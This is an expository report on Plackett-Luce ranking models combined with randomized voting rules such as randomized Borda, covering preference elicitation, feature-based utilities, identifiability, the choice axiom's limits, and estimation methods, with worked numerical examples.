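# Plackett-Luce ranking models and randomized voting rules for group decisions

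## The group decision problem and the basic terms

The Plackett-Luce model is a probability model for rankings. It gives each alternative a weight and builds a ranking from the top down, with higher-weighted alternatives more likely to take the next place at each step. A randomized voting rule takes a set of rankings and gives each alternative a probability of winning, whereas an ordinary voting rule names a single winner. The model comes from statistics and psychology, and the voting rules come from economics. A group can use them together to reach a decision when its members have ranked few or none of the alternatives. The model predicts the rankings, and the voting rule converts the predictions into winning probabilities.

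*A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a hiring decision to motivate combining Plackett-Luce models with randomized voting rules. A committee has to choose among candidates who differ in experience, technical skills, communication skills and so on, and there are too many for its members to rank. A computer system therefore asks other employees about their preferences and predicts the committee's choice from their answers. The committee, which makes the decision, is called the key group, and the employees who answer questions are called the regular group. This report calls members of both groups agents and the candidates alternatives. The method also works when a single group both answers the questions and makes the decision, which is the case that most earlier research on preference elicitation (the design of questions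 that reveal preferences) had studied.

An employee's answers can help predict a committee member's preferences because the model applies the same coefficients to everyone. The coefficients determine how an agent with given recorded features values a candidate with given recorded attributes. If engineers in the regular group favour technical skill, the model predicts that engineers on the committee will favour it too. If committee members differ from their colleagues in ways the features do not capture, the prediction will be inaccurate, and asking the same colleagues more questions will not correct it.

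The hiring example began as a smaller problem in Bhattacharjya and Kephart's 2014 paper, *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, in which a manager, Zoe, compares four candidates on four attributes. She drops Diane because Chris does at least as well on every attribute. She then drops Bob because Alice's advantages clearly outweigh his one-point lead in communication in the table of scores. To choose between Alice and Chris, Zoe decides she would trade one of Alice's six years of experience for one more point of technical skill. With that trade, the hypothetical Alice is at least as good as Chris on every attribute, so Alice gets the job. This procedure suits one person with a short list, but it has no step for settling disagreement between several people, which a voting rule provides.

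The full method starts with features and ends with a winner distribution, which gives each alternative's probability of winning. Someone first records the features of agents and alternatives as numbers. A coefficient matrix B, unknown at the start, turns the features of an agent and an alternative into a utility, and the Plackett-Luce model turns the utilities into a probability for every possible ranking. The system then picks an agent and a question to maximize the expected information per unit of cost. The question might ask for a comparison of two candidates or a full ranking of ten. The system adds the answer to the data, re-estimates B, and repeats until the budget runs out. It uses the final estimate to compute how the key group is likely to rank the alternatives, then applies a randomized voting rule to get the winner distribution.

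### Rankings, points and winners

Suppose that n agents decide among m alternatives. A ranking is one agent's order of all m alternatives from best to worst, without ties, and a profile is the collection of all the agents' rankings. Rankings do not show strength of preference. An agent who finds two alternatives almost equal may submit the same ranking as an agent who thinks one of them is hopeless. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an alternative. The voting rules below do not use utilities, but the model uses them to predict rankings, and they are also used to assess how well an outcome serves the group.

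A scoring rule assigns points s₁, s₂, …, sₘ to the positions in a ranking and adds up each alternative's points across the profile. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other position. Borda gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last, so an alternative gets one point from an agent for every alternative the agent ranks below it.

In its ordinary, deterministic form a scoring rule elects the alternative with the most points. The randomized form counts the points in the same way and then elects each alternative with probability proportional to its total. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) gives the definition that is now standard, which in words is:

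probability that a wins = (total points of a) ÷ (n × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ))

The denominator is the total number of points the agents hand out. It does not depend on how they rank the alternatives, which makes later calculations much easier.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the rules with three agents' votes over three alternatives. The votes are a₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ a₃, a₁ ≻ a₃ ≻ a₂, and a₂ ≻ a₁ ≻ a₃. Under Borda, a₁ gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, a₂ gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and a₃ gets 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

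| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality points | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance under randomized plurality | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Borda points | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance under randomized Borda | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |

Both deterministic rules elect a₁. Both randomized rules are most likely to elect a₁ but give a₂ a substantial chance. Randomized Borda also elects a₃ with probability 1/9, although all three agents rank a₁ above it.

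Either lottery can be run by drawing a ballot from a hat. For randomized plurality, each agent puts in one ballot, and the alternative at the top of the drawn ballot wins. The rule is also called random dictatorship, because one randomly chosen agent decides alone. In the general version, each voter gets several ballots for a first choice, fewer for a second and fewer still for a third, and one ballot is drawn from the lot. Gibbard (1977) quotes this proposal, by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Randomized Borda with three alternatives gives each agent two ballots for first place, one for second and none for last, so the three agents above put in nine ballots, five of which name a₁.

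*Optimal Voting* (2026) points out that adding the same number to every position's points leaves a deterministic scoring rule unchanged but alters a randomized one, which stays the same only if all the points are multiplied by the same number. In the example, using Borda points of 3, 2 and 1 instead of 2, 1 and 0 changes the totals to 8, 6 and 4. The deterministic winner is still a₁, but its chance in the lottery falls from 5/9 to 4/9, and the chance of a₃ doubles to 2/9. A group that adopts a randomized Borda rule therefore has to specify how many points last place receives.

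Plurality and Borda can also disagree about which alternative is most likely to win. *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting with lotteries (Brandt, 2017), gives an example in which three agents rank a over b over c and two rank b over c over a. Under plurality, a wins with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5. Under Borda, a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2, so b's chance of winning is 7/15 and a's is 6/15. b does better under Borda because no agent ranks it last, whereas plurality counts only first places.

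### Why the model treats preferences as random

Most earlier elicitation methods assumed that an agent has one fixed ranking, which the right questions will uncover. Zhao and colleagues instead give each agent a probability for every ranking. There are two distinct reasons to do this.

People can answer the same question inconsistently. In *Stochastic choice and preferences for randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked subjects the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, while others came in a row, and subjects were told that these questions would repeat. A large majority varied their answers in both cases. The share was 71 percent for repetitions in a row, according to the later overview *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, and varying answers in one setting correlated strongly with varying them in the other. Forgetting might explain a changed answer after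 a long gap, but it can hardly explain one when subjects have just seen the question and know it is the same. Some of the variation therefore seems to come from the process of choosing itself.

The other reason is that the system lacks information about the agent, whose own ranking may be firm. For example, the model assigns the same utilities to two engineers with identical recorded features, though one of them may have worked with a candidate and been unimpressed. Here the probability describes the system's knowledge, not any wavering by the agent. A probability of 0.7 that an agent prefers a₁ to a₂ may mean that she would say so seven times in ten, or that seven in ten people with her features would say so every time. The formula is the same for both readings, and we cannot tell them apart from data with one answer per person.

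In the three-vote example, the rankings were certain, so a₁'s 2/3 probability of winning came entirely from the draw. When the rankings are also uncertain, the winner distribution is the average of the rule's probabilities over all possible profiles, weighted by how likely each profile is. Even three agents and three alternatives allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Zhao and colleagues assume that the key agents' rankings are independent, and they avoid enumerating the profiles by working with each alternative's expected score.

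### Why a group might accept a lottery

Some use of chance is hard to avoid. Brandt notes that if one agent prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, no deterministic rule can pick a winner without favouring one of the agents or one of the alternatives. Ordinary voting rules usually break ties by drawing lots. Athenians chose officials by lot and regarded the practice as a mark of democracy. Today, authorities use randomization to allocate school seats and public housing, and organizers use it to select the members of citizens' assemblies (*Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, 2025).

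Using a lottery to make the decision itself, rather than to break a tie, needs more justification. Its main attraction is that a minority keeps some chance of getting its way. When two agents prefer a and one prefers b, majority rule satisfies the same two people every time, while a proportional lottery gives the third a 1/3 chance. Brandt also calculates that the lottery lowers an agent's average probability of getting the preferred alternative from 2/3 to 5/9, and the draw may produce a winner that most of the group opposes. Another advantage of randomized plurality and randomized Borda is that they are strategyproof, meaning that no agent can gain in expected utility by misreporting a ranking. Groups that find these arguments unpersuasive may still find the winning probabilities useful, since Zhao and colleagues also interpret them as scores that show how far one alternative is ahead of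 another.

### Where the parts come from

The Plackett-Luce model is named after two people who approached it differently. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one item over another should stay the same regardless of which other items are available. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a probability distribution over all the orderings of a set of objects and applied his results to election data, among other things. The RDocumentation page for *PlackettLuce*, an R package for fitting the model, credits both and lists the finishing orders of races and consumers' preferences among products as typical data.

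Brandt traces the formal study of voting by lottery to Zeckhauser in 1969, followed by Peter Fishburn and Michael Intriligator in the early 1970s. Gibbard then asked under which such schemes voters never gain by voting dishonestly. His first example was drawing a ballot from a hat, though he called his examples unattractive. He proved that every scheme with this property is a mixture of schemes in which a single voter has all the influence and schemes that can elect only one of two fixed alternatives. He judged any such mixture "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide.

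Later authors have viewed these rules more favorably. *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework* (Barberà, 1979) describes the strategyproof schemes that treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike. According to the restatement of this result in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022), each of these schemes is a mixture of a rule based on positions in the rankings and a rule based on head-to-head comparisons. The position-based rules are the randomized scoring rules defined above, as long as a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one. Randomized Borda is a rule of both kinds. Heckelman (2003) developed and analysed it under the name in his title, *Probabilistic Borda rule voting*, and Brandt and colleagues remark that several authors rediscovered it, apparently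 without knowing of Barberà's work.

Combining uncertain voters with a lottery also predates 2018. *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) proposed averaging the individuals' choice probabilities and then drawing the group's choice from the average. This is equivalent to randomized plurality when each individual probability is the chance that an agent ranks the alternative first. In *Towards a Theory of Elections with Probabilistic Preferences*, Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977) compared simple majority with the proportional lottery for two candidates and voters unsure of their own preference, and found that each rule had attractive properties the other lacked. In their model, nobody can observe a voter's choice probabilities. Zhao and colleagues estimate these probabilities, for any number of alternatives, from recorded features and from answers to questions that the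 system selects and pays for.

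## Modelling each person's ranking from features

At each step down a ranking, the Plackett-Luce model picks one of the remaining alternatives with probability proportional to its weight, a positive number. If w₁, w₂, …, wₘ are the weights of a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, the probability of a full ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks:

P(a₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ … ≻ aₘ) = w₁/(w₁ + … + wₘ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₘ) × … × wₘ₋₁/(wₘ₋₁ + wₘ)

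Agents can also answer smaller questions. In the framework of Zhao and colleagues, the system shows an agent l alternatives and asks for the top k in order. The formula then has k factors, and its denominators contain only the alternatives shown:

P(a₁ ≻ … ≻ aₖ ≻ the other l − k) = w₁/(w₁ + … + wₗ) × … × wₖ/(wₖ + … + wₗ)

Setting k = 1 gives the probability of a top choice, w₁/(w₁ + … + wₗ). If only two alternatives are shown, this becomes the probability that the first is preferred to the second, w₁/(w₁ + w₂). Setting k = l − 1 gives the probability of a full ranking of the alternatives shown.

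Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, illustrate the formulas with four friends choosing among four restaurants. Each friend gives a different sort of answer. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a₁ to a₄, the probabilities are:

| Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking a₂ ≻ a₃ ≻ a₄ ≻ a₁ | 0.2/1 × 0.3/0.8 × 0.4/0.5 | 0.06 |
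| Top two of four: a₄, then a₃ | 0.4/1 × 0.3/0.6 | 0.2 |
| a₃ ≻ a₄ ≻ a₁, with no view on a₂ | 0.3/0.8 × 0.4/0.5 | 0.3 |
| a₃ chosen from a₁, a₂ and a₃ | 0.3/0.6 | 0.5 |

### Two derivations

Luce's principle that the odds between two items stay constant is known as his choice axiom. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, writes it as an equation. For any set S that contains x and y,

P(x from {x, y}) × P(y from S) = P(y from {x, y}) × P(x from S)

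The formula for a top choice follows from the axiom if no probability is zero. Let any alternative r be the reference, and let the weight of x be the odds of x against r when only those two are available, so that r has weight 1. By the axiom, these odds are the same in the full set, so the probability of each alternative there is its weight times the probability of r. The probabilities sum to 1, so the probability of x is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The axiom also keeps the odds the same in every smaller set, so the formula holds there too.

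The axiom is about single choices, so extending it to rankings requires assuming that the agent builds the ranking from the top and that each pick depends only on which alternatives are left. *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) calls this repeated selection. Building the ranking from the bottom, by repeatedly eliminating the worst alternative, generally produces different probabilities.

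The second derivation starts from utilities. Suppose an agent has utility uᵢ for alternative i, adds an independent random error to each utility, and ranks the alternatives by the totals. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, in which an error falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). Let wᵢ = exp(uᵢ), and convert each total Vᵢ into a "finishing time" Tᵢ = exp(−Vᵢ), so that the highest total has the earliest time. Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives

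P(Tᵢ > t) = exp(−wᵢt)

This is an exponential waiting time with rate wᵢ. Alternative i finishes first with probability equal to the integral of wᵢ × exp(−(w₁ + … + wₘ)t) from t = 0 to infinity, which is wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₘ). Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so when the first alternative finishes, the remaining times of the others have the same distributions as at the start. Second place is therefore determined in the same way among the remaining alternatives, and repeating the argument gives the full ranking formula.

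The older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used normal errors rather than Gumbel errors (also called double exponential). According to *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Holman and Marley showed that replacing the normal errors with Gumbel errors makes the model equivalent to the choice axiom. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, note that with Gumbel errors, sorting alternatives once by noisy utility gives the same ranking model as picking them one at a time, but that the two methods give different models with other error distributions.

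### Adding features

So far each agent has a separate weight for each alternative, and nothing connects one agent's weights with another's. Features supply the connection. Let z be the list of an alternative's K features and x the list of an agent's L features. The utility is

u = z′Bx

where the coefficient matrix B has K rows and L columns. Written out, u is the sum of bₖₗ × zₖ × xₗ over every pairing of an alternative's feature with an agent's feature. Statisticians call this form bilinear, because it is linear in z for a fixed agent and linear in x for a fixed alternative. Zhao and colleagues print the product as x′Bz while giving B the same K rows and L columns, which works only if K equals L, as it does in their simulations. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, use the consistent form.

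Take three hotels, described by price and guest rating on scales from 0 to 1. Each agent has two features: a constant equal to 1, and a thrift score between 0 and 1. Let B be

| | Constant | Thrift |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −1 | −2 |
| Guest rating | 2 | 0 |

The constant column gives the tastes of an agent with zero thrift, and the thrift column gives the change in those tastes as thrift rises from 0 to 1. In this example, thriftier agents mind price more but care about ratings just as much. For an agent with thrift 0.5, x = (1, 0.5) and Bx = (−2, 2), so each unit of price lowers utility by 2 and each unit of rating raises it by 2. The Grand, with price 0.5 and rating 1, has utility −1 + 2 = 1. The Park (0.2, 0.5) has utility 0.6, and the Lodge (0.1, 0.1) has utility 0.

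| | Utility, thrift 0.5 | Top-choice chance | Utility, thrift 1 | Top-choice chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 1 | 0.491 | 0.5 | 0.408 |
| Park | 0.6 | 0.329 | 0.4 | 0.369 |
| Lodge | 0 | 0.180 | −0.1 | 0.224 |

The weights for the first agent are e¹ = 2.718, e⁰·⁶ = 1.822 and e⁰ = 1, which sum to 5.540. The ranking Grand ≻ Park ≻ Lodge has probability 2.718/5.540 × 1.822/2.822 = 0.317.

Raising thrift to 1 lowers all three utilities, but only the differences between them affect the ranking probabilities. The Grand's lead over the Park shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, so its chance of ranking above the Park falls from 0.599 to 0.525. Grand ≻ Park ≻ Lodge is still the most likely ranking, at 0.254, but Park ≻ Grand ≻ Lodge is almost as likely, at 0.238.

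The example also shows how much the assumption that agents rank from the top down affects the probabilities. Under the model, the first agent ranks the Lodge last with probability 0.557. If the agent instead eliminated hotels from the bottom, with chances inversely proportional to the weights, that probability would be 0.522, even though the two procedures agree on every choice between just two hotels.

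B has K × L coefficients regardless of the number of agents and alternatives, so in this example four coefficients cover every guest and hotel. The model can also predict preferences for an alternative that nobody has ranked yet, as long as its features are recorded. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) describes the same use for a new product on the market. One drawback is that two alternatives with identical recorded features always get identical utilities. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) avoids this by adding an intrinsic utility for each alternative, the same for all agents, to capture any general appeal the features miss. Each alternative then needs its own coefficient, and there is no data to estimate it for a new alternative.

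### Coefficients that no data can determine

Adding the same constant to all of an agent's utilities multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels out of every fraction. For example, utilities of 4, 3.6 and 3 for the three hotels would give the same chances as the utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 in the table. Rankings therefore cannot show whether an agent likes all the hotels or dislikes them all.

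An agent's feature can therefore enter the model only through an interaction with a feature of the alternatives. If an analyst adds a term for age that is the same for every hotel, the term cancels, and the analyst cannot estimate its coefficient from any number of rankings. Age can matter only by changing how much the agent cares about price, rating or some other attribute on which the hotels differ. The constant in the agents' list does not cancel, because it multiplies the hotels' own features.

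Zhao, Liu and Xia give the exact condition for identifiability, which means that different matrices B always lead to different ranking probabilities. The condition uses two matrices. The first contains the agents' features, with one row per feature. The second contains the differences between each alternative's features and those of a baseline alternative. The model is identifiable if and only if both matrices have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. This requires at least L agents and at least K + 1 alternatives. The two guests and three hotels above just meet the condition.

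Their example of a failure has two buyers, with incomes 0.5 and 1, and two cars. One car has price 0.6 and fuel economy 0.2, and the other has price 1 and fuel economy 0.5. Two cars are too few to determine the coefficients for two features. The coefficients (−1, 8/3) and (1, 0) for price and fuel economy, each multiplied by income, fit equally well, because both put the second car ahead by 0.2 for the poorer buyer and by 0.4 for the richer one. Yet the first set implies that richer people are more averse to high prices, and the second implies that they are drawn to them.

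The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of how new buyers will rank the same two cars, but it can change predictions once a third car is added. Suppose the third car costs 1 and has fuel economy 0.2. The first set of coefficients gives the richer buyer a 0.401 chance of preferring it to the cheaper of the original cars, and the second gives 0.599. A committee that learns its coefficients from a short list of candidates and then adds more could have the same problem.

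The condition is easy to meet with more data. Zhao, Liu and Xia drew random groups of people from a survey of sushi preferences and found that the condition failed at most 0.23 percent of the time for groups of ten. Meeting it guarantees only that enough data would determine the coefficients, not that a limited number of answers would estimate them precisely.

### What a shared B assumes

Using one B for the regular group and the key group means assuming that each feature has the same effect in both. For example, being thrifty must change a manager's modelled preferences in the same way as a clerk's.

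The agents must also be equally predictable. Doubling every entry of B leaves the order of the hotels unchanged but raises the first agent's chance of ranking the Grand first from 0.491 to 0.631. A committee whose members share the employees' tastes but apply them more consistently would therefore need a larger B.

A related problem arises when the regular group varies too little. Suppose every employee whom the system questions has thrift 0.5. The system can learn from their answers that Bx = (−2, 2) for people like them, but it cannot separate the constant column of B from the thrift column. A matrix with −2 and 2 in the constant column and zeros under thrift would fit the answers just as well. For a committee member with thrift 1, the original matrix gives the Grand a 0.408 chance of first place, and the alternative gives it 0.491. Similarly, if only committee members have a trait, such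 as responsibility for the budget, the system can learn its effect only by questioning some committee members.

There is little evidence for a shared B. In the simulations of Zhao and colleagues, a single B generated the preferences of both groups, so the assumption was true by construction. Zhao, Liu and Xia came closer to a real test with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They estimated coefficients from 4,000 people and predicted the pairwise preferences of the other 1,000. Including the agents' features (gender, age, the time taken to fill in the questionnaire and a constant) improved the predictions of the single Plackett-Luce model in every version of the test, so coefficients learned from some people did carry over to others. But the split was random, so both sets of people came from the same population. The test did not show whether coefficients carry over between groups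 with different interests, such as managers and staff.

### Near-duplicate alternatives

The best-known objection to the model is to its choice axiom, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the economist Daniel McFadden's version, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. Then a blue bus joins the route, differing from the red one only in colour. The model gives all three options equal weight, so it predicts that the commuter will take the car one time in three. Intuitively, the commuter should still take the car half the time, with the two buses sharing the other half.

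The same thing happens with the hotels. Suppose an identical hotel, the Grand Annexe, opens next door to the Grand. For the agent with thrift 0.5, the weights now sum to 8.259.

| | Before | Model's prediction with the Annexe | If the Annexe only splits the Grand's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 0.491 | 0.329 | 0.245 |
| Grand Annexe | – | 0.329 | 0.245 |
| Park | 0.329 | 0.221 | 0.329 |
| Lodge | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.180 |

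Under the model, the chance that one of the two Grands comes first is 0.658, up from 0.491, although the agent has no new reason to like either. Under randomized plurality, this increase would directly raise the two hotels' combined chance of winning. If agents submitted their actual rankings, the two hotels would split the Grand's first places and their combined chance of winning would stay the same, so the error comes from the prediction, not from the voting rule. In the hiring problem, two candidates with near-identical records would get too large a combined chance of winning.

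The model also misjudges the rest of the ranking. If an agent ranks the Grand first, we would expect the Annexe to come second almost every time. The model gives it only a 0.491 chance, because the agent chooses again among the three remaining hotels as if the first choice had revealed nothing about the Annexe. In the Gumbel derivation, the errors for the two hotels are independent, but an unrecorded reason for liking one would almost certainly apply to the other.

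An older example, from the economist Gérard Debreu, uses only choices between two options. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2* describes a traveller who is indifferent between Rome and Paris, and also between Rome and Paris plus a dollar. The traveller chooses 50–50 in both cases, so all three options have equal weights in the model. The traveller should then choose Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone only half the time, but real travellers would always take the dollar.

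The axiom applies to each agent separately, which weakens the objection somewhat. Suppose half the commuters have weights of 9 for a bus and 1 for the car, while the other half have the reverse. On average, the red bus gets half the trips. Adding the blue bus raises the buses' combined share to 18/19 in the first half and 2/11 in the second. The average is 56.5 percent, much closer to 50 than the 66.7 percent the model predicts for a single undecided commuter. Duplicates distort the group's totals less when the recorded features capture more of people's differences.

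### How well the model fits real rankings

Seshadri and colleagues compared the plain Plackett-Luce model, with one set of weights for everyone and no features, with a model that drops the choice axiom. In their contextual repeated selection model, agents still pick from the top down, but an alternative's utility is a sum of terms, one for each remaining rival. The researchers fitted both models to four fifths of each dataset and scored them on the rest by the negative logarithm of the probability given to each ranking, so lower scores are better.

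| Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Contextual model |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Election, Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| Election, Dublin West | 6.36 | 5.86 |
| Election, Meath | 8.46 | 7.56 |
| PREF-SOC collection | 5.52 | 5.54 |

A uniform model, which treats all 3,628,800 orders of ten sushi as equally likely, would score 15.10. Plackett-Luce gave a new person's ranking about 2.4 times the probability that the uniform model would, and the contextual model gave it about 5 times, both as geometric averages. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained. On the PREF-SOC collection, the more flexible contextual model did no better than Plackett-Luce.

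In the elections, the two models predicted a voter's first choice about equally well, but the contextual model was better at predicting the places just below it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters list the candidates of one party and then stop. This would be a natural example of the duplicate problem, because a voter who has chosen one candidate is more likely to choose another from the same party. The difference between the models therefore matters less for randomized plurality, which uses only first choices, than for randomized Borda, which also counts lower places.

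In the sushi test by Zhao, Liu and Xia, predictions were most accurate when the model learned from only each person's top six or seven items, and adding the lower places made them worse. The researchers attribute this to noise, since people have no strong preferences among things they dislike. The model cannot represent this indifference separately because it uses the same utilities for every place.

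A group with enough data can check the model before relying on it. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether pairwise comparisons fit the two-alternative case of Plackett-Luce, and finds that testing this model takes roughly as much data as estimating it.

### Other models and their costs

One remedy is a mixture model, which assumes the population contains several types of agent, each with its own B. The probability of a ranking is the average of its probabilities under each type, weighted by how common the type is. The mixture accounts for differences between people that the features miss, and it reduces the duplicate problem as the two halves of the commuting population did. However, the choice axiom still holds within each type.

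Mixtures require more informative answers. Zhao and Xia proved that without features, even a mixture of two types is not identifiable from top choices and pairwise comparisons alone, though it is identifiable from ranked top threes. This matters for a system that asks short questions to save money. Overfitting is also a risk. In the sushi test, agent features improved mixtures of two or three types when people had ranked at least their top five, but could reduce accuracy when the rankings were shorter. An ordinary mixture without features needs a separate strength for every item in every group. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) reduces the number of strengths by sorting the items into blocks as well as the people into groups.

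When the differences between people follow recorded features, a simpler option is a Plackett-Luce tree. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes software that divides people into subgroups by the values of their features and fits a separate model to each subgroup. The tree can capture a sudden change in preferences at a certain age, for example, where a bilinear utility would fit a straight line. However, each subgroup's model is fitted to fewer rankings than a single model for everyone would be.

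General random utility models replace the Gumbel errors with others. Changing the distribution alone doesn't solve the problem with the two buses, because if the errors are independent and have the same distribution, three equally good options must each come first one time in three, by symmetry. Correlated errors solve it by letting the commuter's feelings about buses that morning affect both buses. General models are harder to compute, because the probability of a ranking becomes an integral over all the utilities that would produce it, usually with no closed formula. Azari Soufiani and colleagues estimate their general model by repeated random simulation, but still keep the errors independent across alternatives.

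In *DATELINE*, Han (2018) computes each item's weight as the exponential of a neural network's output, so features can affect utility in ways that a bilinear formula cannot express. The weights still enter the Plackett-Luce formula, so near-duplicates cause the same trouble as before. Han also models unreliable respondents, using probabilities for how often each worker puts a lower-ranked item first. The paper proves error bounds but leaves experiments on real data to future work. The simpler model is easy to estimate because it has a single best solution, which a network lacks.

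The contextual model of Seshadri and colleagues deals with duplicates most directly, but it needs a coefficient for every ordered pair of alternatives, or 90 for ten alternatives. In simulations with a given number of rankings, its squared error grew with the square of the number of alternatives, whereas the error of Plackett-Luce grows only linearly. A compressed version needs fewer coefficients. Neither version uses features, so neither can predict preferences for an alternative that nobody has ranked.

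The best choice of model may depend on how much data a group has. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) compares Plackett-Luce, with utilities linear in the features, to a flexible model that assumes neither linear utilities nor the Plackett-Luce form. It uses simulated rankings of four items whose true utilities were not linear. When the errors were independent and Gumbel, Plackett-Luce predicted better from 500 rankings despite having the wrong utilities. The two models were close at 2,000 rankings, and the flexible model was ahead on every measure at 10,000. A committee with a few hundred answers from colleagues may therefore get better predictions from Plackett-Luce. In another setting, the errors produced rankings that no Plackett-Luce model could reproduce. Giving Plackett-Luce nonlinear utilities there helped marginally at most, which suggests that a group worried about duplicates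 will gain little from changing only the utility formula.

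## Estimating the model and its uncertainty

Given a matrix B, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Estimation works in the other direction, inferring B from the answers people gave. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the B that gives those answers the highest probability. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities produces tiny numbers, so the calculation uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

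Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for a ranked top k out of l gives one term for each pick, with uᵢ = zᵢ′Bx:

log P = sum over p = 1, …, k of [uₚ − log(exp(uₚ) + … + exp(uₗ))]

The log-likelihood is the sum of these expressions over all the answers. Each term is a linear function of B minus a convex function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so the log-likelihood is concave. Any local maximum that an algorithm finds is therefore also a global maximum. Zhao, Liu and Xia prove that the log-likelihood is strictly concave if and only if the features meet the identifiability condition given earlier. Strict concavity means that at most one B maximizes it.

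The gradient gives the direction in which to change B. For the coefficient that links an alternative's feature zₖ to an agent's feature xₗ, it is

xₗ × sum over picks of (zₖ of the alternative picked − expected zₖ among those available)

where the expectation uses the model's current probabilities. At the best B, the observed and expected features balance over the whole dataset.

In the three-hotel example, estimation starts from B = 0, so every hotel is equally likely at each pick. An agent with thrift 0.5 ranks Grand ≻ Park ≻ Lodge.

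| Pick | Price, observed − expected | Rating, observed − expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grand, from all three | 0.5 − 0.267 = 0.233 | 1 − 0.533 = 0.467 |
| Park, from the last two | 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.283 | 0.667 |

The agent's features are 1 and 0.5, so the gradient is (0.283, 0.667) for the constant column of B and half that for the thrift column. Adding the gradient to B gives the hotels utilities of 1.01, 0.49 and 0.12, and the probability of the agent's ranking rises from 0.167 to 0.295. The price coefficient is now positive, but it was negative in the matrix used earlier. The agent preferred the most expensive hotel, which also has the best rating, and one ranking is not enough to tell which attribute mattered.

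### Choosing a fitting method

Repeating this step with a suitable step length is gradient ascent. Newton's method also uses the second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix, and usually needs only a few iterations. For a model with a few dozen coefficients and a few hundred answers, maximum likelihood with Newton's method or a standard optimizer is the default choice.

Minorization-maximization (MM) suits the model without features, where each alternative has its own weight. In each round, it replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current estimate and lies below it elsewhere, then maximizes the simpler function. This gives a short formula:

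new weight = number of times picked ÷ sum of 1/(total weight available), over the picks where the alternative was available

The last place does not count as a pick. For the three votes from the first section, a₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ a₃, a₁ ≻ a₃ ≻ a₂ and a₂ ≻ a₁ ≻ a₃, every weight starts at 1. The alternative a₁ was picked three times. It was available three times among three alternatives and once among two, so its new weight is 3 ÷ (3/3 + 1/2) = 2. The same formula gives a₂ a weight of 1 and a₃ a weight of 0.4. One round raises the joint probability of the votes from 0.0046 to 0.0173.

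An MM round never lowers the likelihood and has no step length to tune, but progress can be slow. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends a different iteration, Newman's method for pairwise comparisons, to full rankings. The MM formula does not apply directly to B, because each coefficient affects many weights at once. In *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) fit a model with a separate utility for each item and coefficients for features. They alternate between MM for the utilities and Newton's method for the coefficients.

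Composite marginal likelihood breaks each ranking into smaller events, usually pairwise comparisons, and maximizes the sum of their log-probabilities. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, showed that under Plackett-Luce the estimate converges to the truth only if each position in the ranking is either left out or compared with every lower position at equal weight. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking breaks this rule. For the agent with thrift 0.5, the Grand ranks above the Park 59.9 percent of the time overall but only 57.6 percent of the time when the two are neighbours, and collecting more rankings does not close that gap.

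The method is most useful for models whose full likelihood has no closed form. With normal errors, Zhao and Xia's version was both faster and more accurate than an earlier method. With Plackett-Luce and ten alternatives, it was faster but less accurate than two iterations of an algorithm that approaches the maximum likelihood estimate. A committee with a few hundred answers gains little from splitting them, since the full likelihood is easy to compute.

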